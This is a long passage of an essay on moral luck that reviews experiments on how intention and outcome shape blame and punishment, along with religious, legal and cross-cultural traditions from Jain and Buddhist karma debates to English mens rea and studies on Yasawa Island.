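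Distraction has a similar effect. In experiments that Kupfer and colleagues review, adults judged accidents more harshly while doing a second mental task, although they could still tell that the harm was accidental. Their judgments of failed attempts did not change. This fits the two-process model, because only accidents give people both a reason to blame someone, the harm, and a reason to excuse them, the lack of intent, and resolving that conflict takes effort. Young, Cushman and colleagues had earlier found signs of the same conflict in brain scans of people judging accidents, but not failed attempts.

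### The trembling hand

People might act differently when money is at stake than when they respond to a story. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, designed a game in which a player's choice can go wrong, as if her hand had slipped. The first player divides $10 between herself and a second player by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. On the selfish die, four faces give her all the money, one splits it evenly and one gives it all to the second player. Another die usually produces an even split, and the third usually gives everything to the second player. Her choice of die shows what she wants, but each die can produce any of the three results.

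The second player could raise or lower the first player's earnings by up to $9, at no cost to himself. He decided in advance how to respond to each of the nine combinations of die and result. The experimenters carried out only one decision in ten, so that the first player had little reason to choose a fair die just to avoid punishment.

Punishment depended more on the result of the roll than on the choice of die. Across 30 pairs, a selfish result cost the first player $4.29 on average compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one cost her $1.47. Eleven second players responded only to the result, fourteen responded to both the result and the die, and none responded to the die alone. The other five always gave the full $9.

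Some of the $4.29 had nothing to do with judging the first player. In another version, she had to roll a single die with equal chances of each result, and a selfish result still cost her $2.17, probably because people were evening out the money. That leaves $2.12 as the penalty for an unlucky roll when she had some control over it. This is still more than the penalty for a selfish choice, but with so few players the difference may not mean much. The player who punished her had also lost the money, and a bystander might have been more forgiving.

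Cushman and colleagues suggested that people punish accidents because doing so teaches others to avoid them. Martin and Cushman (2015) developed the idea in *To Punish or to Leave*. Someone who doesn't realise she is harming you has no bad intention for you to punish, but if you punish the result, she may learn to be more careful. A person who punishes results also cannot be fooled by false excuses. When you are deciding whether to keep a partner, by contrast, you need to predict what she will do next, and her intentions are a better guide to that than accidental outcomes.

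They tested this with a simpler game that had two dice and a stake of $4. Some players could fine or reward the person who rolled, and others could leave her for a new partner. Of the 31 who could fine or reward, 14 took account of the choice of die and 14 of the result. Of the 31 who could leave, 24 took account of the choice and only eight of the result. The contrast is less clear than these figures suggest, because 12 people in the first group responded the same way whatever happened, mostly by giving away the full $2. Excluding everyone in either group who did this, 74% of those who could fine or reward responded to the result, against 29% of those who could leave. Including them, the figures are 45% and 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

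*Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* found a similar division in a game where players contribute to a common fund. People gave more weight to what a player had actually contributed when deciding on a fine, and to what she had meant to contribute when deciding whether to exclude her. They also considered whether earlier punishments had worked.

One difficulty for the teaching proposal is that a player who chose the fair die has already done the best she could, so punishing her for a bad roll can only teach her not to bother. Martin and Cushman accept this, but they think people have a rough urge to retaliate that usually teaches something useful outside the laboratory, though not in their game. That may be true, but neither dice game measured whether anyone learned from being punished. The contrast between punishing and leaving is better evidence for the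 proposal, since a general bias towards results should affect both.

### When intentions are worth the effort

Kupfer and colleagues offer a broader explanation. In their model, people consider a wrongdoer's state of mind when the expected benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The benefits include a more accurate judgment and better future cooperation, and the drawbacks include mental effort and social risk. People adjust both how much they try to find out about the wrongdoer's state of mind and how much weight they give it relative to the outcome.

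How much weight people give to intentions and outcomes depends on what the judgment is for. Knowing someone's intentions helps you choose a partner, but you can often deter harm without knowing the intentions behind it. Judging also affects the judge's own reputation, and she won't improve it by listening to excuses when others want swift condemnation. The model can explain why people look less closely at intentions when they praise, since praise takes little effort and rarely provokes retaliation. In the first dice game, choosing the generous die instead of the fair one did not significantly increase a player's reward. Kupfer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to strict liability and to differences between societies.

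A model this flexible could explain any result, because one can choose the costs and benefits afterwards to fit. The distraction experiments are a better test, since the researchers themselves make it harder to think about intentions. But if effort were the whole explanation, distraction should also affect judgments of failed attempts, and it doesn't. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that overriding one's response to a harm takes extra effort, which restores much of Cushman's two-process model. They also acknowledge that few studies have directly tested whether people interpret a relative's mental states more charitably than a stranger's.

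### Whether people are right to count results

Kneer and Machery conclude that Nagel's puzzle largely disappears, because most people who compare the two cases do not think the unlucky agent acted worse or deserves more blame. A majority can be wrong, so their better argument is that the third claim is appealing because of hindsight bias, which would give philosophers less reason to trust it. This argument works only if people should judge an act by how risky it was at the time. That seems right to me about blame, but it is a moral assumption that a consequentialist who judges by actual outcomes would reject.

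Hindsight also does not explain why some people wanted to punish Anna more than Beth even with both stories in front of them. Kneer and Machery reply that punishment may serve to deter people, so it need not track blame. But they had asked how much punishment each mother *deserved*. Over a third of the participants gave different answers for the two mothers, so at least for them, some of the puzzle remains.

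Explaining why people give weight to results does not justify doing so either. The model of Kupfer and colleagues also explains why American partisans are less forgiving of an accident when the person who caused it belongs to the other party, but few people would conclude that a judge should do the same.

If punishing results really does make people more careful, the teaching proposal could justify doing so. The justification would be consequentialist, like Abelard's reason for punishing the mother who smothered her baby, and would not imply that the unlucky person is more to blame. It would also apply mainly where nobody can see how carefully someone acted. In the dice game everyone can see which die a player chose, so punishing selfish choices would teach the player more than punishing bad rolls. Cushman himself, in a 2009 interview with the Harvard Gazette, encouraged policymakers to ask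 whether it might be fairer to focus on intent. On the road, a crash may be the only reason the police find out that Sally was drunk. That is a good reason to test more drivers, but not to treat John more gently than Sally if the police stop him on his way home.

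## Intention and outcome in religious and legal traditions

Every society has to decide what to do with people who kill by accident or try to kill and fail. The answers do not show a steady progression from looking only at the harm to considering the person's state of mind. More than two thousand years ago, Indian monks were already arguing about people who killed without meaning to, and modern courts still convict some people without considering what they intended.

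### The baby and the gourd

Buddhists and Jains both believe in karma, the process by which people's deeds affect what happens to them in this life or a later one, but they have disagreed about what gives a deed its karmic effect. In Thanissaro Bhikkhu's translation of the *Nibbedhika Sutta*, the Buddha tells his monks, "Intention, I tell you, is kamma" (the Pali form of "karma"). In this teaching, people make karma by intending something, whether they act on it with their bodies, in speech or only in thought.

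The *Sutrakritanga*, an early Jain scripture, makes fun of this idea. In it, the Jain monk Ardraka meets some Buddhists on his way to see Mahavira, the Jain teacher who lived in the Buddha's time. One of them tells him that a man who roasts a gourd on a spit, believing it is a baby, is guilty of killing, but a man who roasts a baby, believing it is a gourd, is not, and that Buddhists could break their fast on the meat. In Jacobi's 1895 translation, *Jaina Sutras, Part II*, the Buddhist's second pair of examples involves mistaking a man for part of a granary. Bollee (1999), in *Adda or the Oldest Extant Dispute Between Jains and Heretics*, argues that the word Jacobi translated this way means a lump of oilcake, which someone might more plausibly want to cook.

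The man with the gourd matches Grace in the failed attempt, and the man with the baby matches her in the accident. Bollee notes that the scripture exaggerates the Buddhist view and makes it look ridiculous. The detail of the meal is certainly unfair to the Buddhists, but the verdicts do seem to follow from what the Buddha said about intention. Ardraka first replies that self-controlled monks cannot accept that someone who harms living beings unintentionally is free of guilt. He adds that nobody could make such a mistake and that only an unworthy man would speak of it. It is sensible to doubt the excuse, but that is no reason to blame a man who really was mistaken. Ardraka then accuses the Buddhists of eating sheep that people have killed and seasoned for them, and says that anyone who eats such food does wrong, even in ignorance.

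Jains thought of karma as a kind of matter that enters the soul (Balbir 1997, *Jain-Buddhist Dialogue*). If so, there is no obvious reason why only intended harm should let it in. Another part of the *Sutrakritanga* (Wisdom Library's English translation) describes a farmer who acquires bad karma by accidentally cutting his rice while weeding. It also says that a man sins if he kills a friend whom he has mistaken for an enemy. But neither man is as innocent as Grace, because the farmer meant to cut weeds, which Jains also regard as living beings, and the other man meant to kill somebody.

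In *The Teaching to Upāli*, a Buddhist account of the dispute, a Jain layman sets out to refute the Buddha's view that mental acts are more blameworthy than the bodily acts Jains rank first. The Buddha asks him about a scrupulous Jain monk who destroys many tiny creatures as he walks. Upāli replies that his teacher does not consider this "greatly blameworthy" unless the monk intends it, and he admits that intention belongs to the mind. The Buddha then argues that no swordsman could kill everyone in the town of Nālandā in an instant, but a sage with supernormal powers could burn it to ash with one thought of hatred. The second argument is an odd way to defend the importance of intention, because it ranks mental acts by the damage they can do.

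Balbir warns that a Jain who challenges the Buddha in these dialogues always ends up confounded or converted, as Upāli does, so the story is weak evidence of what real Jains would have conceded. But some Jains did move toward the Buddhist view. In *Harmless Souls*, Johnson and Bhargav discuss a later Jain work, the *Pravacanasara*, in which a monk who takes the care his rules require acquires no karma from the harm he still does. Karma then depends on whether he was careless, which is close to the Buddhist view and closer still to the modern idea of negligence.

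Buddhist monastic law considered both intention and outcome. *Intention, Action, and Outcome* (2023) examines the four offences for which a monk can be expelled, including murder. In one set of cases, a monk pushes his elderly father to hurry him to a meeting, and the father falls and dies. The Buddha asks the monk what he was thinking, and clears him because he did not mean to kill. If the monk did mean to kill his father, he must leave the order if the father dies, but has committed a lesser, though still grave, offence if the father survives.

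The Japanese scholar Mori Shōji concluded from such rules that intention was not very important, since a monk who has a bad intention but neither acts on it nor achieves anything receives the lightest penalty. *Intention, Action, and Outcome* reaches the opposite conclusion, because a monk who lacks the intention usually goes free even if someone dies. The two observations are compatible because expulsion for murder requires both an intention to kill and a death. The rules could also prohibit careless conduct itself. One monk threw himself off a mountain and survived by landing on a basket-weaver, who died. The Buddha cleared the monk of murder but forbade monks to throw themselves off mountains.

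### Benefit and intention in China

The Mohists, followers of the Chinese thinker Mozi from the fifth century BCE, judged conduct by its benefits and harms to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Mohism, they wanted to make society richer, more populous and more orderly. They condemned lavish funerals and long mourning for having the opposite effects. They denied that giving a father such a funeral was the act of a good son, even if the son thought he was honouring him. They also justified reward and punishment by their effects on behaviour.

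Yet Mozi appealed to intention when a critic, Wu Mazi, asked why he praised himself and blamed Wu Mazi when neither of them had accomplished anything. In the translation on the Chinese Text Project website, Mozi asks him to imagine a fire. One man is fetching water to put it out and another is holding fuel to feed it, but neither has had any effect yet. Wu Mazi says he approves of the first man's intention and disapproves of the second's, and Mozi replies that he feels the same about his own intention and Wu Mazi's. A consequentialist could reach this verdict from expected outcomes, since water is likely to help and fuel is likely to do harm, but Mozi and Wu Mazi discuss what each person intends rather than what is likely to happen.

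Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, disliked the Mohists' way of reasoning. His book opens with a king asking how to profit his state, and Mencius asks why he must speak of profit when there are benevolence and righteousness. The word he objects to, *li*, is also the Mohists' word for benefit. In a later passage he meets Song Keng, who is going to persuade two kings to call off a war by showing them that it is unprofitable. Mencius admires the aim but not the argument. If the kings make peace for profit, he says, ministers will serve their rulers and sons their fathers for profit too, and the state will perish. The war would end either way, so Mencius objects to the kings' motive. But he defends the objection by predicting a disaster, so a Mohist who believed the prediction would have to agree with him.

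Mencius did not always put intention first either. When a disciple suggested that scholars had not earned the food their patrons gave them, Mencius asked whether the disciple fed workmen for their intentions or for their work. The disciple said for their intentions, but admitted he would not feed a man who broke his roof tiles and defaced his walls while intending to earn a meal. He had to accept that he paid for results. Mozi and Mencius each had reason to use the standard now associated with the other, since Mozi was judging a person's worth and Mencius was discussing wages.

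### Accidental killers in Israel and Athens

The biblical books of Numbers and Deuteronomy set aside six cities of refuge for people who killed by accident. In Deuteronomy's example, a man is cutting wood when the head flies off his axe and kills his neighbour. The dead man's nearest kinsman, the "avenger of blood", might hunt him down, so the woodcutter may flee to one of the cities. To decide whether a killing was murder, the community has to consider whether the killer hated the victim, lay in wait, or used an iron tool or a stone large enough to kill.

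In Numbers, a man who kills unintentionally must stay in a city of refuge until the high priest dies. If he leaves earlier, the avenger may kill him, and he may not pay a ransom to go home early. His innocence of murder therefore saves his life but does not restore his freedom, so the city is partly a shelter and partly a punishment.

The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic legal rulings from about 200 CE, draws finer distinctions among accidents. A man must go into exile if a heavy roller he is pushing down a sloping roof falls and kills someone, but not if he was pulling it up. The rule may reflect how much care each task calls for, since anyone letting a weight down should expect it to slip. The Mishnah is much stricter about injuries and damaged property. A person must pay for the damage he does whether he acted deliberately or by mistake, even if he was asleep.

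In Athens, Draco's homicide law of about 621 BCE also sent accidental killers into exile. The victim's close male relatives could pardon the killer, but only if they all agreed. If the exile stayed away from the places the law named, such as border markets and athletic games, anyone who killed him faced the same charge as for killing an Athenian. The surviving inscription begins with killing without premeditation, and historians disagree about whether a lost passage dealt with murder. Michael Gagarin argued that the opening words mean "*even* if" someone kills without premeditation. If he is right, Draco's law distinguished deliberate from accidental killing but punished both with exile.

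Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BCE, gave a fuller account of why accidents excuse people. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, an act is voluntary if it originates in the agent and she knows the particular circumstances. One of his examples of ignorance resembles Grace's accident: someone gives a man a drink to save his life, and the drink kills him. Aristotle did not think that ignorance always excuses. The agent must be sorry afterwards, or her act is "not voluntary" rather than involuntary. Someone who acts in ignorance because he is drunk is responsible for having got drunk, and Aristotle mentions lawmakers who doubled the penalty in such cases.

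Later in the same work he distinguishes harms by what the agent could have expected. A harm is a misfortune if nobody could reasonably have expected it, and a mistake if the agent could have expected it but acted without malice. If the agent knew what she was doing but acted in anger, she did an injustice without being an unjust person. She is wicked only if she chose the harm deliberately. Aristotle's "mistake" is much like negligence, so the idea of judging people by what they should have foreseen is at least as old as most theories of intention.

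### The Islamic maxim and its limits

In a saying that opens al-Bukhari's ninth-century collection, the Prophet Muhammad teaches that actions are judged by intentions. He contrasts people who emigrated for the sake of God with those who emigrated for worldly gain or to marry, so the saying concerns motives as well as intentions. Muslim jurists applied it most directly to worship. Someone who eats nothing all day because she is busy has not performed a fast, since she did not intend one. The principle also appears near the beginning of the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s.

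The maxim had less force in court, because jurists thought that judges could rule only on what was outwardly apparent and had to leave the rest to God. Most jurists held that a husband who pronounced a divorce as a joke had divorced his wife. Under the Majalla, anyone who directly damaged another person's property had to pay even if the damage was unintentional, but someone who caused damage indirectly was liable only if he acted deliberately.

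The Quran requires a person who kills a believer by mistake to free a slave and to compensate the victim's family, unless they forgo the payment. A deliberate killer could face death in retaliation. Most schools of law added an intermediate category for someone who meant to strike the victim but not to kill him. As in Numbers, they inferred the killer's intention, and therefore the category, largely from the weapon. Abu Hanifa, an eighth-century jurist, did not count killing with a heavy stone as fully deliberate, but most other jurists did.

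### The guilty mind in English law

Anglo-Saxon laws required a killer to pay the dead person's family a sum called the wergild. The amount depended on the victim's rank, not on the killer's intention, but intention could affect what else he owed. Under a law of King Alfred from the late ninth century, a man carrying a spear over his shoulder had to pay the wergild if it ran someone through, but he could avoid an additional fine by swearing that he had not done it on purpose.

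The *Leges Henrici Primi*, an unofficial collection of laws from about 1115, contains both principles. One rule is that whoever does wrong unknowingly must knowingly make amends. The collection also includes a Latin phrase meaning that only a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, makes a person guilty. The phrase came from a sermon on perjury by Augustine, who said that only a guilty mind makes the tongue guilty. For Augustine, a man who swears that it has rained is not a perjurer if he mistakenly believes it has, but he is one if he believes it has not, even if it has. Since perjury depends on what the speaker believes, the phrase was not yet a general theory of crime.

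The collection also includes the case of a man who falls out of a tree and kills someone below. If he could not help it, he is innocent. If the victim's relative still insists on revenge, the relative may climb the tree and fall on the man in the same way.

The Church did much to make states of mind matter more. Priests used handbooks of penance that set different penalties for the same deed, depending on the sinner's state of mind. One associated with Theodore, a seventh-century archbishop of Canterbury, required one year's penance for an accidental killing and three for a killing in anger. Penance was supposed to heal the sinner, so priests had an obvious reason to ask what was in his mind. Twelfth-century theologians took this interest further, and Abelard took it furthest. Canon lawyers, who worked on Church law, held that a man who killed by accident was not guilty if he was doing something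 lawful with proper care. But if he was doing something unlawful, many held him responsible for whatever followed. Anscombe later proposed much the same rule.

The thirteenth-century English treatise *Bracton* borrowed from canon lawyers and made the will to harm essential to crime. The courts were slower to excuse people. Someone who killed by accident usually needed a royal pardon and could lose his goods even with one, and Parliament formally abolished this forfeiture only in 1828. In the seventeenth century the judge Edward Coke gave lawyers the longer version of Augustine's phrase that they still quote: an act does not make a person guilty unless the mind is guilty.

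Historians have long disagreed about how strict early English law was. Frederick Pollock and Frederic Maitland, in *The History of English Law* (1895), thought it made people answer for almost any harm they obviously caused. Oliver Wendell Holmes had argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that liability began with revenge, which already involves blame. "Even a dog," he wrote, "distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." In 1926 Percy Winfield called the idea of absolute liability a myth. Elizabeth Papp Kamali argued in *Felony and the Guilty Mind in Medieval England* (2019) that medieval jurors already understood a felony to involve a wicked state of mind.

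The doubts are reasonable, because a list of payments does not show how neighbours settled a particular death. Thomas Green's work on medieval juries suggests that jurors sometimes altered the facts of a killing to save a defendant they thought did not deserve to hang. The early laws may also have left out intention because it was hard to prove. In 1477 Chief Justice Brian said that a court could not try a man's thoughts, since the devil himself does not know them. But under Alfred's law, the man with the spear still had to pay the wergild after swearing that he meant no harm, so early law required compensation even where it was lenient about punishment.

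### Graded intention, strict liability and negligence

Modern criminal law grades many serious offences by the defendant's state of mind. The American Model Penal Code, which legal scholars and judges published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, uses four levels. Any of them could apply to Grace if her co-worker died.

| Mental state | What it requires | What Grace might have done |
|---|---|---|
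| Purpose | She aims at the death | Served poison in order to kill him |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain he will die | Served powder she knew was deadly, only to see whether it dissolved |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a serious, unjustified risk and ignores it | Suspected that the powder was poison but used it anyway |
| Negligence | She is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it | Overlooked a large warning on the container |

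The Code treats both killing with purpose and killing with knowledge as murder. In defining murder, it therefore gives little weight to the distinction between intended and foreseen deaths on which double effect depends, though a separate defence might justify the tactical bomber. English juries may also find that a defendant intended a death if he knew it was virtually certain. Lawyers call this oblique intention, a term close to Bentham's own.

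Some offences require no proof of a guilty mind. Kupfer and colleagues cite drunk driving in England and selling alcohol to a minor in the United States. In civil law, a person who breaks a contract is generally liable whatever her intentions, and strict liability also covers unusually dangerous activities, defective products and nuclear accidents. Courts and lawmakers more often require a guilty mind when the penalty is severe. The American felony murder rule is an exception, because a robber can be guilty of murder if someone dies during the robbery, even if he never meant to kill. It resembles the canon lawyers' rule about unlawful acts.

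Some forms of strict liability depend on the outcome, while others depend only on what a person did. A manufacturer normally has to pay for a defective product only if it harms someone. But an English driver who is over the alcohol limit commits an offence even if he does not know he is over it and gets home safely. Sally and John would both be guilty of this offence, although only Sally hit a child.

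Lawmakers give several reasons for not requiring proof of a guilty mind. They want to protect victims and to make whoever can best prevent the harm responsible for taking care. A manufacturer can test its products, for example, whereas a customer usually cannot. Evidence about a person's state of mind can also be hard to obtain, and Kupfer and colleagues report that some scholars think it is not worth gathering for a small traffic fine. These reasons mainly concern the rule's effects. They can justify making a careful manufacturer pay without implying that it is to blame, but they are less convincing when the law also sends someone to prison. Kupfer and colleagues find no single accepted principle for deciding which laws should require a guilty mind.

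Negligence is a third standard. It is usually objective, comparing what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what they were actually thinking. In the English case of *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the man teaching her. The court held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, even though she had good intentions and was probably driving as well as she could.

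In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. If B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, failing to take the precaution is negligent when B < P × L. Suppose a $500 fence would remove a 1% chance of an injury costing $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000, so the owner would be negligent not to build the fence. This is close to judging by expected outcomes, but it uses a reasonable person's estimate instead of the owner's. Many courts use a looser idea of reasonable care, and a strict believer in rights might object to weighing a neighbour's safety against the price of a fence.

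A driver who takes every reasonable precaution is not negligent, even if he hits and kills a child who runs into the road. But the outcome still matters in a civil claim, because nobody can sue a careless driver for an injury that did not happen.

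## Experiments on intention across societies

Laws and scriptures record how judges and teachers weighed intentions, but ordinary people may have judged differently. Psychologists can ask people directly, but before 2016 they had mostly asked people in large industrial societies. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and the villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

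### Four wrongs and five excuses

In the main part of the study, 322 people each heard four stories, in which a man takes someone's bag, poisons a well, hits somebody or eats a forbidden food. One story described the act as deliberate and another as an accident, as when the man mistakes the bag for his own. The other two did not state his intention, but one gave him a reason to do it, such as seeing valuables in the bag, and the other gave him a reason not to. People rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him. A motive affected their answers about as much as a stated intention, so the researchers combined the stories into two groups, "high intent" and "low intent".

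Overall, high intent multiplied the odds of a one-step harsher rating by about five. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If half the people who hear about an accident rate it "bad" or worse, the odds of such a rating are one to one. If the act were deliberate, the odds would be five to one, and 83% would rate it that way. The factor was 20 for theft and seven for poisoning, which would raise the same half to 95% and 88%. For the food taboo it was only 1.5, which would raise the half to 60%, and even that effect could be due to chance.

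Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but it had no significant overall effect among the Yasawans and the Himba. The Hadza gave it little or no weight when they judged theft and poisoning, although people across the ten societies thought these two wrongs did the most harm.

In the second part, the researchers varied a man's reason for hitting someone. People almost everywhere, including Yasawa, largely excused him if he was defending himself or had to get past the other man to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in both Western places even thought self-defence praiseworthy. Insanity and honest mistakes, such as wrongly thinking he was breaking up a fight, made people much more lenient in the Western places but not at all on Yasawa. No society was more lenient when the man hit a weak person because he sincerely believed it was good to toughen him up.

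Barrett and colleagues concluded that the role of intentions in moral judgment varies between societies, but that every society gives some weight to people's reasons for acting. Their evidence from Yasawa for the second claim was that people there accepted self-defence and necessity. In J. L. Austin's terms, however, these are justifications rather than excuses. Someone who judged only by outcomes could accept both, because hitting a person can stop an attack or help to put out a fire. The Yasawans rejected insanity and mistake, which are excuses that depend on the state of mind of the person acting.

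### Whether the answers are comparable

The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, questioned whether ideas such as "bad person", "on purpose" and "punish" are similar enough across cultures for researchers to compare ratings. The Yasawans gave much the same mild ratings to every act, and he suggested that they may have thought the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale. He also noted that the theft story involved strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another, and that they are more tolerant of stealing from outsiders, such as tourist resorts.

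Clark Barrett replied that experienced ethnographers had helped design and translate the stories. He added that ratings of badness, punishment and reputation rose and fell together, as one would expect of moral judgments. If people had meant "bad" in a non-moral sense, as in a bad piece of tuna, they would not have wanted punishment as well. But he granted that much or even all of the variation might come from differences in how people interpreted the stories. This is a large concession, because the paper's main conclusion was that people's moral judgments differ, not just their answers to the questions.

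Mercier (2016), in *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, also pointed out that in the supplementary data, Yasawans tended to judge deliberate wrongs as worse and more deserving of punishment, but expected less deliberate ones to do more damage to a man's reputation. Combining the three ratings hides both tendencies.

The result for food taboos is also hard to interpret. In Los Angeles the forbidden food was dog meat, and Barrett reported that people there were more or less neutral about eating it, whether or not the man knew what it was. If people see nothing wrong with an act, learning that it was unintentional can't make them judge it less harshly. Earlier studies suggested that intentions matter less for disgusting acts than for harmful ones, but Kupfer and colleagues report that the difference disappears in newer experiments that give people equally clear information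 about intent in both cases. One of these experiments was in Iran, where purity is an important moral value.

### Norms against reading minds

In some Pacific societies, people say nobody can know what another person is thinking, and they discourage speculation about it. Anthropologists call this "opacity of mind". In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues tested whether these norms explain the Yasawan results. They compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India as indentured labourers, and 561 Americans and Canadians. Both Fijian groups strongly value family and community, but only the Yasawans have opacity of mind norms.

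Their stories included failed attempts as well as accidents, and people rated each act from −2 to +2. The table compares each group's judgments of a failed attempt and an accident.

| Group | How bad the act was | How much punishment it deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.20 points milder | 0.15 points milder |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.85 points harsher | 0.55 points harsher |
| North Americans | 0.50 points harsher | 0.46 points harsher |

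Only the Yasawans thought the accident was worse, though only slightly, and the difference in punishment could be due to chance. These comparisons are between ratings from the same group, so they depend less on how each group uses the scale. The Yasawans rated accidents 0.81 points worse than harmless acts, so they were not simply choosing the middle of the scale. They also rated deliberate harm 0.29 points worse than accidental harm, so intention did affect their ratings somewhat.

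Given the Indo-Fijian results, a strong sense of community is probably not enough to make people focus on outcomes. But the results don't show that opacity norms are responsible, because the two Fijian groups also differ in other ways. The Yasawans live in small, remote villages, while most of the Indo-Fijians lived near a city.

A second experiment tested the norms more directly. Before judging a story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would and would not want from them. Yasawans who listed thoughts rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse, and nearly a full point more deserving of punishment, than those who listed actions. The Canadians' judgments did not differ significantly between the two tasks. McNamara and colleagues concluded that Yasawans can judge by intentions but think of them less readily. The task may instead have suggested an answer,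 since it also asked whether God punishes people for their thoughts.

Although the stories made it clear that the harm was unintended, the Yasawans on average rated it as neither deliberate nor accidental. The other groups' ratings were more than a point closer to "accidental". If the Yasawans doubted that the harm was an accident, they had a reason to judge it severely even if they cared about intentions. The Jain monk Ardraka expressed a similar doubt when he said that nobody could mistake a baby for a gourd. McNamara and colleagues mention that the Yasawans may have had such doubts, and note that they believe sorcery can cause illness and death. Mercier likewise suggests that people may discount claims of accident when they do not trust one another, because anyone can make a wrong look accidental.

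The anthropologist Alan Rumsey's research on the Ku Waru people of Papua New Guinea, described in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021), supports this interpretation. In legal disputes, the Ku Waru say that only God can know why a person did something. But parents and children there talk about lying far more than North American families do. The norm may therefore be a warning not to believe what people say about their own intentions, rather than a sign that intentions don't matter. An English chief justice gave a similar warning in 1477, which is not usually taken as evidence that the English had no interest in minds.

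### Kinship

In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues proposed a more general cause: intensive kinship, in which people live in extended families, marry cousins, belong to clans and own land together. People in such societies have less choice about whom to deal with and already know one another's obligations, so they may gain less from working out each other's intentions. Ignoring intentions may also keep the peace, because two clans can agree that someone died even when the killer's clan is sure it was an accident and the victim's clan is sure it was murder.

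They tested the idea on the data from the ten societies. Ethnographers who did not know the hypothesis described kinship at each site, and coders scored the descriptions. As kinship intensity rose by one standard deviation, the difference between ratings of deliberate and accidental theft shrank by 0.53 standard deviations. The difference shrank by 0.30 for hitting and 0.22 for poisoning, but did not change significantly for the food taboo. People in societies with more intensive kinship also gave less weight to excuses and justifications.

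This pattern is suggestive, but ten societies are very few, and the two with the least intensive kinship are also the only two Western ones. Those two probably differ from the other eight in many other ways, including their courts and police. Leaving out Los Angeles barely changes the result, but the sample still includes Storozhnitsa, the other Western society. Schooling is an unlikely explanation, because Yasawans spend more years in school than the Hadza or the Himba. The Himba are a problem for the theory, however. They have less intensive kinship than the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, but intention had no significant effect on their judgments and changed Sursurunga ratings by 0.85 standard deviations.

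Curtin and colleagues also searched older ethnographies of 146 societies for rules of strict liability. They found enough information on 38 societies, and judged that 16 clearly had such rules and ten had them in part. The Suku of Central Africa, for instance, demanded two slaves for any killing. Strict liability was somewhat more common where kinship was more intensive, but the estimate was too imprecise to support the theory. It was compatible with anything from a one-third drop in the odds of strict liability to more than a tripling for each standard deviation increase in kinship intensity.

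Some of the classifications are also doubtful. The Northern Paiute of the western United States are classified as having strict liability because families demanded payment even for an accidental killing. But the same ethnographer reported that families were more willing to accept payment for an accident than for a murder, so they did care about intention. Three-quarters of the strict-liability cases involved a death, and people may have treated smaller harms differently.

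### Religion

In 2001, Adam Cohen and Paul Rozin reported that American Jews and Protestants differed in how they judged immoral thoughts that people don't act on. *Morality of Mentality and Culture* (Wormley, Moon and colleagues, 2025) traces the research to Jimmy Carter's admission to *Playboy* that he had lusted after women in his heart. Both groups condemned immoral acts, but Protestants were harsher towards someone who only thought about an immoral act, such as having an affair. In the study of sexual thoughts, the gap was fairly large (Cohen's d = 0.71). It shrank most when the researchers controlled for how far people agreed that thoughts matter morally as much as actions. This explains less than it seems to, because people who agree with that will naturally judge bad thoughts harshly.

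The original samples were small and included only American students. Wormley and colleagues repeated the study of sexual thoughts, using a plan that other researchers had reviewed in advance, and again found that American Protestants, but not American Jews, judged immoral thoughts as negatively as immoral actions. They also tested Jews in Israel, Protestants in Brazil, Catholics in Ireland and non-religious people in China. Americans were generally more lenient about immoral thoughts than people of the same religion elsewhere, so religion is only part of the explanation.

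This leniency is compatible with the weight that people in Los Angeles gave to intentions, because an immoral thought is not an intention. Abelard, for example, would have excused a man who thought about an affair but decided against it. A person can excuse accidents because nobody intended them and also think that idle thoughts do no harm. Cohen and Rozin's work is therefore better evidence about which mental states people condemn than about why some people punish accidents. Protestantism does not seem to prevent people from punishing accidents, since all 72 Yasawans in the second Fijian experiment were Protestants.

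### Cultures or contexts

Barrett and Saxe argue against dividing cultures into those that consider minds and those that do not. Their best evidence comes from Madagascar, where many people believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children even if the couple did not know they were related, and the ritual that repairs the disaster is the same either way. Yet the same people distinguish accidents from deliberate harm when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills his chicken. An accident calls for an apology and repayment, while deliberate harm goes before a village assembly and the culprit must pay extra. Americans also tend to ignore intentions when someone breaks a speed limit but not when someone drives recklessly.

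Their statistical argument is weaker. They point out that, in the ten-society study, ratings depended more on the combination of society and type of wrong than on the combination of society and intention. But the first combination measures how seriously each society takes each wrong, not how much it cares about intentions. In a fairer comparison, the effect of intention varied about as much between societies as between types of wrong, so both culture and context seem to matter.

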